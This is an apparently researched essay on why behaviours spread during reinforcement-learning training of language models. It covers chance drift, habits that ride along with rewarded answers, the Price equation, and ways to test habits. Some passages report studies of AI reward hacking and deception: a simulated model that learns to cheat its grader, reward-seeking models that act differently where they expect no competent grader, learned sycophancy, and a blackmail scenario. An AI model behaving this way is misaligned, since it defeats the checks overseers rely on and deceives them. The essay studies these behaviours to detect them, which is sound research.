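
In an intermediate case, the model has a separate logit for each combination of right or wrong answer and tic or no tic. Suppose two-thirds of both the right and the wrong answers contain the tic. By the same formula, the tic's share rises among right answers and falls among wrong ones. As training removes the wrong answers, the tic ends up more common than it was at the start. A real model shares its parameters across many contexts, and nobody has established which of these cases describes it best.

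### Simulations with an even start

Geodesic's toy model had two equally rewarded actions and one worse action. When training followed the average update, the good action that was more likely at the start came to dominate. Geodesic then made the two good actions equally likely at the start and drew finite samples, as real training does, using GRPO's update without the division by the standard deviation. Runs from the same starting point ended with different action probabilities. These differences were smaller when the batches were larger and the learning rate was lower.

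Another of Geodesic's simulations shows that a model can first learn a lower-reward action if the higher-reward one starts out rare enough. One action represented doing a task honestly and had a reward of 0.8, because the simulated model could solve only 80% of the tasks. The other represented cheating the grader and had a reward of 1. When cheating started out rare enough, the model first learned to do the task honestly. With more training it switched to cheating, because the average update always leads to the highest-reward action eventually. In the sampled version, a few chance draws of cheating early on could lead a run to cheat from a starting point that had looked safe.

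Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran GRPO on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs began with equal probability, each of five runs ended with one of them dominant. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two in one run each. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the output that began as the most probable dominated in all five runs.

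Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, a classic model in probability theory in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion of each colour eventually settles, but at a level that differs from one urn to the next, because the early draws affect it so strongly.

They also argue that the losing behaviours cannot recover once they are rare. A behaviour with a probability of 1% has only about an 8% chance of appearing among eight answers, so most updates would not reinforce it. This argument is convincing for an isolated prompt, but over thousands of prompts the behaviour would still appear occasionally, and what the model learned from it on one prompt could carry over to others.

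### Evidence from language models

These ideas are hard to test on most models because their developers do not disclose the training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text included up to three collections of worked maths problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two different styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary prose. The team then applied reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward on grade-school maths questions and counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers.

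In every mixture, the model quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the rest. A 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three formats was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code before finishing its first pass through the questions. Its accuracy rose fastest during this period. The share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end, which suggests that it had lost some alternative methods.

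The winning format was usually the one in which the model had been most accurate at the start, so chance does not explain most of these outcomes. In one case, the model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but TinyGSM won because its answers were more often right and so were rewarded more often.

Another case fits this explanation less well. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training text, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and the TinyGSM format was still more accurate. This time, however, the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant, and the model's final accuracy was lower. Chance could have caused the reversal, but so could the extra training text, which may have made that format easier to improve.

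In the other case, a 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, although at the start prose was its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. The toy models cannot produce this result from their average update, because they assume each behaviour's reward is fixed, whereas a real model gets better at a format as it uses that format in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose.

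A small model trained only on TinyGSM showed the most tic-like change. It began its programs with a description of the problem, at first sometimes in single and sometimes in double quotation marks, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The choice does not affect what the program computes, so this habit plausibly grew without increasing reward. But the model was also adopting other TinyGSM conventions at the time, and the change in quotation marks may have accompanied them. Repeating the training from the same starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

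Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built two competing personas into Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, by training it to answer as "Alice" half the time and "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model nearly always called itself Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same kind of question labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The name itself was not rewarded but spread because it accompanied correct answers, so this result reflects correlation more than chance.

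A second experiment in the same paper compares behaviours whose rewards should be closer to equal. The model had learned three behaviours, each of which answered questions labelled up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The cutoff was 2024 in 80% of its training examples, 2025 in 15% and 2026 in 5%. Reinforcement learning then used only questions labelled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 behaviours should earn about the same reward. If these two had kept their ratio of 3 to 1, the 2025 behaviour's share could not have exceeded 75%, but it reached 81%.

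This result matches what the rich-get-richer effect predicts, but it is weak evidence for the effect. The experiment had a different purpose, and the model may not have reproduced the 3 to 1 ratio exactly before reinforcement learning began. The method of measurement could also matter. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the team measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely next token, which appeared to magnify small imbalances. A behaviour that is only slightly more common than the alternative can therefore look universal.

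Lochab and colleagues looked for the narrowing in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared GRPO with a modified version that makes larger updates for correct answers to which the model currently assigns low probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, the modification raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 68.4% to 73.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed (33.9% against 34.1%). The correct answers also contained a wider variety of equations on average across the benchmarks. *G²RPO*, which also proposes extra credit for underused correct approaches, identifies the same problem in GRPO.

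These results show that ordinary GRPO leaves a model with less variety among its correct answers than it could have with little downside. They do not show that the remaining methods survived by chance, since those methods may have been more common from the start or slightly more reliable.

### What limits the effect

Large batches reduce the role of chance, but they do not stop the most common behaviour from becoming more common, because the average update already favours it. If developers trained the same model several times with very large batches, this rich-get-richer effect would tend to produce the same habit every time, so differences between runs would be harder to find.

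A KL penalty acts on both drift and amplification. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model, the best possible distribution over answers is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same reward get the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities at this optimum equals their starting ratio. If one has gained on the other by chance, the penalty pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the related result that a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability. Proportional gains widen the gap in percentage points but leave the ratio unchanged. However, the same analysis finds that correct answers with a higher starting probability are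 also more likely to gain probability.

The penalty does little to limit the effect of small differences in reward, because $\beta$ is in the denominator of an exponent. With $\beta = 0.04$, if one answer earns 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 12-fold. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself therefore makes answers less varied, whichever algorithm optimises it.

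In practice, the penalty may also be too weak to matter. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a weak penalty gave much the same results as no penalty. A penalty ten times stronger preserved some prose answers, with similar final accuracy, but the model still preferred to answer in code.

The most basic objection is that a handful of logits is a poor stand-in for a language model. Geodesic says that its toy models "definitely aren't proof" of the same effects in language models, and that its results depend on the softmax formula and cover only one task. To test the idea directly, it proposes giving models a harmless trait, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", at several starting rates, then training them with a reward that ignores the trait and measuring how common it is afterwards. Geodesic also suggests repeating the training from one starting model to find out how much the final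 traits vary and whether the first few updates predict them.

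## Behaviours that grow because they accompany what is rewarded

Hitchhiking makes a habit more common in every training run because the habit tends to accompany something that earns reward, whereas luck can make a habit more common in one run and less common in another. Larger samples make the effect of hitchhiking more consistent.

Soubki and colleagues compare this effect with a breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The paper's other comparison, with the long-tailed widowbird, fits less well. When Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, those males mated more successfully. The longer tail itself caused their success, much as a bulleted list itself raises the score when a reward model favours lists,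 so this case is closer to unintended reward.

### The Price equation

Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait. Answers with the trait are right 60% of the time and those without it 40% of the time, so 44% of all answers are right. Now suppose an update multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1. Right answers then make up 48.4% of the total. Wrong answers must fall from 56% to 51.6%, so the update multiplies the probability of each by about 0.92.

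Before the update, 12% of all answers were right and had the trait, and 8% were wrong and had it. Afterwards, these shares were 13.2% and about 7.4%, so the total share of answers with the trait rose from 20% to about 20.6%, even though the update depended only on whether answers were right.

George Price published a general equation for changes of this kind in 1970, to describe how natural selection alters the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for model training. Let $s(x,a)$ measure how much of the trait answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows, and let $P(x,a)$ be the probability of that prompt and answer. The trait level is the average

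$$T = \sum_{x,a} P(x,a)\, s(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[s]$$

An update changes $P$ to $P'$. The factor by which it multiplies the probability of each pair is

$$\omega(x,a) = \frac{P'(x,a)}{P(x,a)}$$

The average of $\omega$ under the old probabilities is 1, because $P \cdot P'/P = P'$ and the new probabilities sum to 1. If the trait score itself also changes, from $s$ to $s + \Delta s$, the new trait level is

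$$T' = \sum_{x,a} P'(x,a)\,(s + \Delta s) = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

Subtracting the old level gives

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 1$, one can write $\mathbb{E}[s]$ as $\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$. The first two terms then form a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

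$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is positive when the update favours answers that show the trait. The transmission term measures changes in the trait score of an answer whose wording is fixed. This term is zero for a trait visible in the text, such as a stock phrase, because a given answer contains the phrase or not, regardless of training. It matters for traits inside the model, since training can change how the model represents the same text.

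In the example, $\omega$ averages about 1.029 over the answers with the trait. When a trait is either present or absent, the covariance is the trait's share times the amount by which this average exceeds 1. Here that is 0.2 × 0.029, or about 0.6 percentage points, as before.

### How far the growth can go

Each round of the update adds slightly more to the effect than the last, about 0.6 points at first and 1.1 points by the eighth.

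| Updates | Right answers | Answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 48.4% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 23.5% |
| 8 | 94.3% | 26.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 27.3% |

If training only makes right answers more common, the trait's share of all answers cannot rise above its starting share among right answers, which is 12 out of 44. A moderate correlation therefore produces only moderate growth. A phrase that goes from rare to nearly universal needs another explanation.

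One possible explanation depends on where the trait appears in the answer. For example, a model might add a closing phrase after 27.3% of right solutions and 14.3% of wrong ones. The solution has already determined the reward by the time the model writes the phrase. Right answers have the same advantage with or without the phrase, so the training updates to the phrase itself cancel on average. The phrase spreads only because right solutions become more common, and its frequency stops rising at 27.3%, when every solution is right.

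Now suppose the phrase opens the answer. The model uses it in 20% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Training directly raises the phrase's probability for as long as this gap in success remains, so the limit of 27.3% no longer applies. Given the same prompt and preceding text, the model chooses at random whether to use the phrase, so comparing answers with and without it is like running a randomised trial. If answers that open with the phrase succeed more often, the phrase must have led the model to write something better afterwards. It therefore contributes to success rather than merely accompanying it, which makes it useful by the definitions used so far.

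On average, ignoring clipping and the division by length, the policy gradient therefore directly raises or lowers a phrase's probability only if the phrase changes the chance of success from that point on. Appearing often in right answers is not enough. A useless phrase can still become more common through earlier choices that do affect success, as the closing phrase does.

A useless habit can also become more likely because a language model uses the same parameters for many different choices. An update that makes careful working more likely might also strengthen other things the model associates with it, including a favourite turn of phrase. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of spillover mainly between occurrences of the same token. It could push the habit past the limit in the table. How often it does so in a large model is unknown, and much of the case for serious hitchhiking depends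 on this.

### A simulation with a known cause

The simulation by Soubki and colleagues isolates the simplest way a behaviour can grow by accompanying what is rewarded. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and a hidden quality alone determined an answer's chance of reward. Every answer had its own logit, so there was no spillover between answers. One setting controlled how strongly a trait correlated with quality, and another controlled how common the trait was.

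Training ran for 2,000 GRPO updates, each on 64 prompts with eight sampled answers per prompt, and every setting was repeated with five random seeds. The hidden qualities and the reward rule were the same in every setting, but the trait became more common when it accompanied good answers and less common when it accompanied bad ones.

However, the trait is harder to lose in the simulation than it would be in a language model. Each simulated answer permanently had or lacked the trait, so a good answer that had it could not be produced without it. A language model can usually write the same solution with or without a given phrase. Training can then keep the solution and drop the phrase, or at least leave the phrase no more common after good solutions than it already was.

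### Correlation within a prompt and across prompts

A trait can also correlate with success for a reason that does not reinforce it. Suppose half of the training questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly. It opens with a cheerful phrase in 80% of its answers to easy questions and 10% of its answers to hard ones, but its answer to any given question is equally likely to be correct with or without the phrase.

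Training would not favour the phrase, because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and within a question the answers with the phrase do no better than those without it. The phrase is associated with correctness only when answers to different questions are pooled, in which case 82% of answers with the phrase are right, compared with 33% of those without it.

The Price equation gives the same result exactly. One can split a covariance over all prompts and answers into an average of the covariances within each prompt and a covariance between the prompts' averages:

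$$\text{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(\omega, s \mid x)\big] + \text{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\omega \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\big)$$

Training changes the probabilities of answers but not of prompts, so the average of $\omega$ is 1 for every prompt. Since a constant has zero covariance with anything, the second term is zero, and only the covariance within prompts remains.

This holds whatever baseline the training method uses. A single baseline for all prompts would also leave the cheerful phrase's frequency unchanged on average, but with more noise.

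Under GRPO, a model learns nothing directly from questions it always or never solves, so a behaviour's correlation with reward matters only on questions the model sometimes solves. A developer looking for hitchhiking in training logs should therefore compare answers to the same question, ideally using only questions with both right and wrong answers.

### Learning to follow hints

In their hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and rewarded only correct answers. A typical question asked for (36 + 22) × 6 and gave four options and a hint such as "My guess is B." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs had no hints. There were three runs per condition. Each run made 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

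Soubki and colleagues tested the models on 512 other questions, each with two versions of the prompt that suggested different wrong options. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignored hints would score 0, even if it always picked the same letter, and a model that always copied them would score 1. They call following the hints sycophancy, although a model that had learned to treat hints as evidence would get the same score.

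The average rewards for following and for avoiding the hint are simple to calculate because a wrong hint was equally likely to suggest any of the three wrong options.

| How often training hints were right | Average reward for following the hint | Average reward for picking another option at random | Did the trained model follow wrong hints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Hardly ever |
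| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Hardly ever |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Almost always |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Almost always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Almost always |

The habit appeared only in conditions where following the hint earned more reward than guessing, which supports the view that the habit helped to earn the reward. A model able to do the sums would have done better to ignore a hint that was right only half the time. But this model was very small, and the experiment limited it to 16 tokens and asked for only a letter, so it had little room to work out the answer.

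*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case with the same structure. A game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Running right worked in training, just as following hints led the small model to correct answers, but it caused trouble when the circumstances changed.

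The hint experiment is good evidence that rewarding only correctness can teach a model to copy other people's mistakes, which matters for safety, but it is poor evidence that a behaviour can spread without helping to earn the reward.

### Features inside the model

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits that people cannot detect by reading the text. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. To track the traits, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which people can interpret.

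Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each of 32,768 features correlated with correct answers, then picked 15 to track. Five had the strongest positive correlations with reward (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five had almost no correlation. The researchers trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so a given answer always produced the same feature values and the transmission term was zero.

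Over 20 GRPO updates, the features with positive correlations generally rose and those with negative correlations generally fell, while the neutral ones stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. In the worked example above, the trait changes along with accuracy until every answer is right. These features levelled off much earlier, which suggests that their original correlation with reward had largely disappeared.

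The direction of the changes fits hitchhiking but also other explanations. Soubki and colleagues did not try to establish what the features represented, so some may have reflected steps that helped the model solve the problems. They also computed the correlations over all questions together, so a feature could have passed their selection merely because it was more active on easy questions, although such a feature should not have changed much during training.

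Another possibility is that some of the features with negative correlations tracked a tendency to keep writing after solving the problem. The prompt gave four worked problems and then the real one, and the grader took the last line of the form "Answer: N" as the model's answer. A base model tends to continue a pattern, so it could solve the real problem and then make up and answer another, which the grader would usually mark wrong. If so, training suppressed a behaviour that was reducing the model's reward.

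When Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers, the transmission term became important for some features. Its average size was 55% of the average total change across the five features with positive correlations, but only 2% across the five with negative correlations. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised one feature's level by about 0.10 because answers that activated it became more common, while transmission lowered it by about 0.15 because the same answers now activated it less. Someone who saw only the overall fall would have wrongly concluded that training was selecting against answers that activated the feature.

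### Explaining a change and forecasting it

In the feature experiment, the change that the Price equation gave for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the change that Soubki and colleagues measured directly. In the hint experiment, the two totals differed by less than 0.033 at the end of training. This close agreement shows that the sampling was accurate, but it is not evidence of hitchhiking. Calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the update, and the Price equation then follows from the definitions alone. It would hold equally well if the rewards were coin flips or if someone had altered the parameters by hand, so the agreement cannot show why the update favoured some answers over others.

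Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the equation as a way of accounting for changes and not of forecasting them. A forecast needs an extra assumption about how the update will change the probabilities. The simplest is that each answer's probability changes in proportion to its advantage, so that $\omega \approx 1 + \eta A$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The expected change in a trait of the text is then

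$$\Delta T \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(A, s \mid x)\big]$$

A developer can estimate the right-hand side before the update, using the answers and their rewards. A measured change much larger than this estimate would suggest spillover through shared parameters. If a trait became more common even though the covariance was zero, correlation with reward could not be the direct cause, and chance or update bias would become more likely.

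The formula applies only to a single small training step. Over a longer run the covariance changes, as it seems to have done for the features that stopped moving after a few updates. A trait that correlates with success at first may stop doing so once the model also succeeds without it, and a new correlation can appear when the model finds another way to solve the problems.

### Varied training and habits that work everywhere

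*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which pressures in training make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can measure and compare explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words. The team reports verifying the framework across different training pipelines and models.

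One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work across many of them. If a run makes 1,000 updates on one kind of task, a trick specific to that task and a general strategy can both benefit from every update. If the run is split equally across ten kinds of task, each specific trick gets only 100 relevant updates, while a strategy that carries over completely still benefits from all 1,000.

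Reward-seeking is the general strategy that most worries safety researchers. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines it as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and then acting accordingly. This differs from exploiting a flaw in the grader. A reward-seeking model may decline to hard-code the results of a programming test because it concludes that a grader would probably notice. The model then behaves as its designers intended, but it might behave differently where it expected no competent grader.

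*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of how a variety of tasks could help reward-seeking spread. The model sorts rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that do not, and gives each kind its own success rate, which improves with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it succeeds more often from the start and the alternative does not improve too fast, or if both start with the same success rate and reward-seeking improves faster. When there are many tasks, practice on one also helps on others. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to become dominant, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

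This result depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking must raise success on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task through reward-seeking does not improve the ordinary skills for it, or vice versa, which its author considers probably unrealistic. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks but is not reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour general skills too, and the model does not establish which general strategy would gain most.

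*Physics of RL* builds on the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It summarises the model as the idea that a pattern of thought that correlates with high reward will increase during training. This is close to the Price equation's selection term, but it applies to motives as well as visible behaviour. Because the idea requires only correlation, it covers patterns that merely accompany success as well as strategies that produce it. *Physics of RL* adds that patterns also differ in how quickly they improve with practice, so one that earns less reward at first may overtake another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that such motives will arise.

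The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect from an attempt to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. That attempt was one person's course project, and the o3 result comes from a single training run, so neither is strong evidence about models in general. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, nevertheless thinks reward-seeking is common in current models.

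Variety in the training tasks should weaken habits that merely accompany success. This is nearly the opposite of its effect on reward-seeking, which is not a superstition because it does lead to reward. Suppose answers with a certain phrase succeed 20 percentage points more often than others on one kind of task, and equally often on nine other kinds. If the phrase is equally common on all ten, the average gap is only 2 points. On some tasks the phrase may go with worse answers, which would reduce the average further. *Spurious Tool Use* found a similar pattern, in which an irrelevant cue lost most of its effect once it matched the type of task less reliably.

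The exception is a habit that accompanies good answers almost everywhere. Pretraining could produce such a habit if, for instance, the model learned a phrase mainly from careful writers on many subjects. Adding more kinds of tasks would not break that correlation.

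## How to test whether a behaviour earns its reward

A developer who notices a phrase spreading during training can start with the contingency measure from animal research, which is the chance of reward with the behaviour minus the chance without it. $\Delta P_x$ is this difference calculated for a single prompt $x$.

Suppose a model answers one question 200 times. It uses the phrase in 80 answers and gets 48 of them right. It gets 54 of the other 120 right. The success rates are 60% and 45%, so $\Delta P_x$ is 0.15. If the grader gives scores instead of passes and fails, average scores replace the probabilities.

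The developer can combine results across prompts by weighting each prompt by $p_x(1-p_x)$, where $p_x$ is the share of answers to that prompt that contain the phrase. The covariance that drives selection within a prompt equals $p_x(1-p_x)\,\Delta P_x$, so a prompt on which the phrase always or never appears contributes nothing.

A positive result does not show that the phrase helped, even within a single prompt. Suppose the model solves a question by algebra half the time, with 80% success, and by trial and error the other half, with 20% success. It adds a closing summary to 70% of the algebra answers and 20% of the others. Answers with a summary are right 67% of the time and answers without one 36%, although the summary does not affect either method's success rate. Comparing algebra answers only with one another would remove this gap, but developers can correct only for differences that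 someone has recorded. Deliberately changing the behaviour or the reward is a more reliable test.

### Rewriting a finished answer

If the grader is a reward model, one can edit an answer and see whether its score changes. Some behaviours are easy to add without altering anything else. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated a higher numerical confidence at the end but were otherwise identical. A cheerful tone is harder to isolate because it runs through the whole text, so another language model has to rewrite the answer and may change other things too.

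Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by rewriting twice:

1. Take an answer that has the behaviour and ask a language model to remove it, changing nothing else.
2. Ask the same model to put the behaviour back into the rewritten answer.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score without the behaviour from the score with it.
4. For answers that lack the behaviour, add it first and then remove it. Average the differences over all the answers.

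For an answer $y$ that has the behaviour, the difference is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the behaviour and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. The score of the original answer does not enter the calculation, so both of the texts under comparison have been through the rewriter.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that did. Typos lower the score, and GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected them without being asked. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after GPT-4o made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the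 two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. As the team added more typos, the RATE estimate, which compares the two rewrites, stayed near zero, but the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain difference in averages moved further from it.

For leading reward models, the plain difference in averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method.

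RATE assumes that the rewriter has the same side effects when adding a behaviour as when removing it, and that these add the same amount to the score whether or not the behaviour is present. This is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer usually adds information and shortening it removes some. Side effects from rewriting are also a problem for later methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewritten answers and acknowledges that the rewrites are imperfect. *BiasReducer* (2026) rewrites answers in both directions, such as by adding and removing formatting, and pools the differences to identify changes caused by the rewriting process.

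Rewriting a response tests the grader, so it is the natural test for unintended reward. It cannot show whether a behaviour helped the model find the answer. If the rewrite leaves the final answer unchanged, an automatic check of that answer gives the same result as before, even if the model would never have reached the answer without the behaviour.

### Resampling from the middle of an answer

To test whether a behaviour helps the model succeed, an experimenter can cut an answer off just before the behaviour begins and have the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will start with the behaviour and others will not. Everything before the cut is identical, so a difference in average reward between the two groups is an effect of the behaviour.

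Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, built this idea into training. They estimated the value of a partial answer $s_t$ by sampling $K$ continuations and averaging their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

The advantage of a reasoning step is $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, the change in the estimated chance of success. On competition maths problems, most steps changed this chance little or not at all. GRPO can therefore give incidental behaviour unearned credit at many steps.

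VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 to 9 times fewer updates, depending on the model, and in less total time despite the extra sampling. Better credit assignment therefore makes learning more efficient, but Kazemnejad and colleagues did not test whether it also leaves the model with fewer useless habits.

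The default of nine continuations is enough for training, where errors average out over many answers, but too few to judge a single step. If the true chance of success is 50%, the average of nine continuations has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Even with the 256 continuations used as a reference, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to individual sentences. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it. They discarded replacements with a similar meaning and measured how much the two sets of final answers differed. Sentences containing a plan or doubt about earlier work influenced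 the final answer more than those containing a recalled fact or a calculation.

An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gave a different ranking in which calculations looked most important. In one problem, the model was heading for a wrong answer of 20 bits until, in its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this rise, because the benefit appeared only after the model had carried out the conversion.

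*Thought Anchors* uses the KL divergence between the two sets of answers, which can be large whether a sentence helps or harms the solution. A test for superstition needs a signed difference in reward. In the successor paper, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a signed measure in one experiment, on screening job applicants. They generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a CV, resampled each chain once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. They then averaged the change in the model's chance of recommending an interview after each kind of sentence. This design suits recurring habits because it measures a habit's average effect across many contexts rather than its exact effect in one.

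Macar and colleagues also found two problems with such experiments. First, a model may express a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the version "without" the behaviour still contains it. They therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Second, when they inserted handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning to discourage it from blackmail, the effect was close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. Experiments that delete words such as "wait" may likewise misjudge the effect of those words.

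In the same blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the model's decision, although a reader might take them for its motive. Text that stands out can therefore have little effect on what the model does, which is a reason to test the effect of a striking habit before trying to explain it.

### Training on shuffled rewards

Rewriting and resampling examine one model at a time, but finding out what made a habit grow requires repeating the training with something changed. One way is to run the same training but shuffle the rewards among the answers to each prompt, which is the closest counterpart to the yoked control in animal research. If three of eight answers were right, three of the eight still receive a reward, but they are chosen at random. The number and size of the advantages stay the same, but they no longer depend on the content of the answers.

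Shuffling the rewards should stop any growth that depends on a correlation with reward. If a habit grows in some shuffled runs and shrinks in others, it is drifting by chance. Growth in nearly all of them suggests that the update formula is the cause.

Shuffling the rewards doesn't reveal every kind of update bias. After shuffling, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so the effect of any rule that only multiplies the advantage, such as GRPO's division by length, also averages out. The rich-get-richer effect disappears too, because it requires some alternatives to earn less than others. Bias from clipping can still show up, since clipping blocks some changes in probability and not others, which can leave a net push. To test for the biases that shuffling hides, a developer can change the formula itself, for example by removing the division by length, and train again with the real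 rewards.

One shuffled run is not enough, because its result can be very different from what random rewards usually do. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to two versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on more carefully selected text. In each of 16 paired runs, both versions learned from the same stored answers and rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but in one run it rose from 13.5% to 80%.

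The earlier version gained only 0.6 points on average from the same material. The effect of meaningless rewards depends on what the model has already learned, so a shuffled-reward control must start from the same model as the real run.

### Planting a harmless trait

When a habit arises by itself, nobody knows for certain what it was correlated with at the start. Planting a neutral trait, as Geodesic proposes, avoids this problem because the experimenter can make it equally common in right and wrong answers before training. Adding an arm with shuffled rewards would show how much of any change depended on the reward.

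Parts of this design have already worked in experiments. Clay and colleagues controlled how often a model produced their chosen film line. They made the line more likely by fine-tuning the model on examples, 20% of which contained the line and 80% other film quotes, and less likely by training the model against it until its probability was almost zero. Barzdukas and colleagues showed how to rule out a peculiarity of the trait as the cause. When they rewarded answers to the questions that "Bob" answered correctly, Bob took over in place of "Alice", so the outcome depended on the reward and not on the name.

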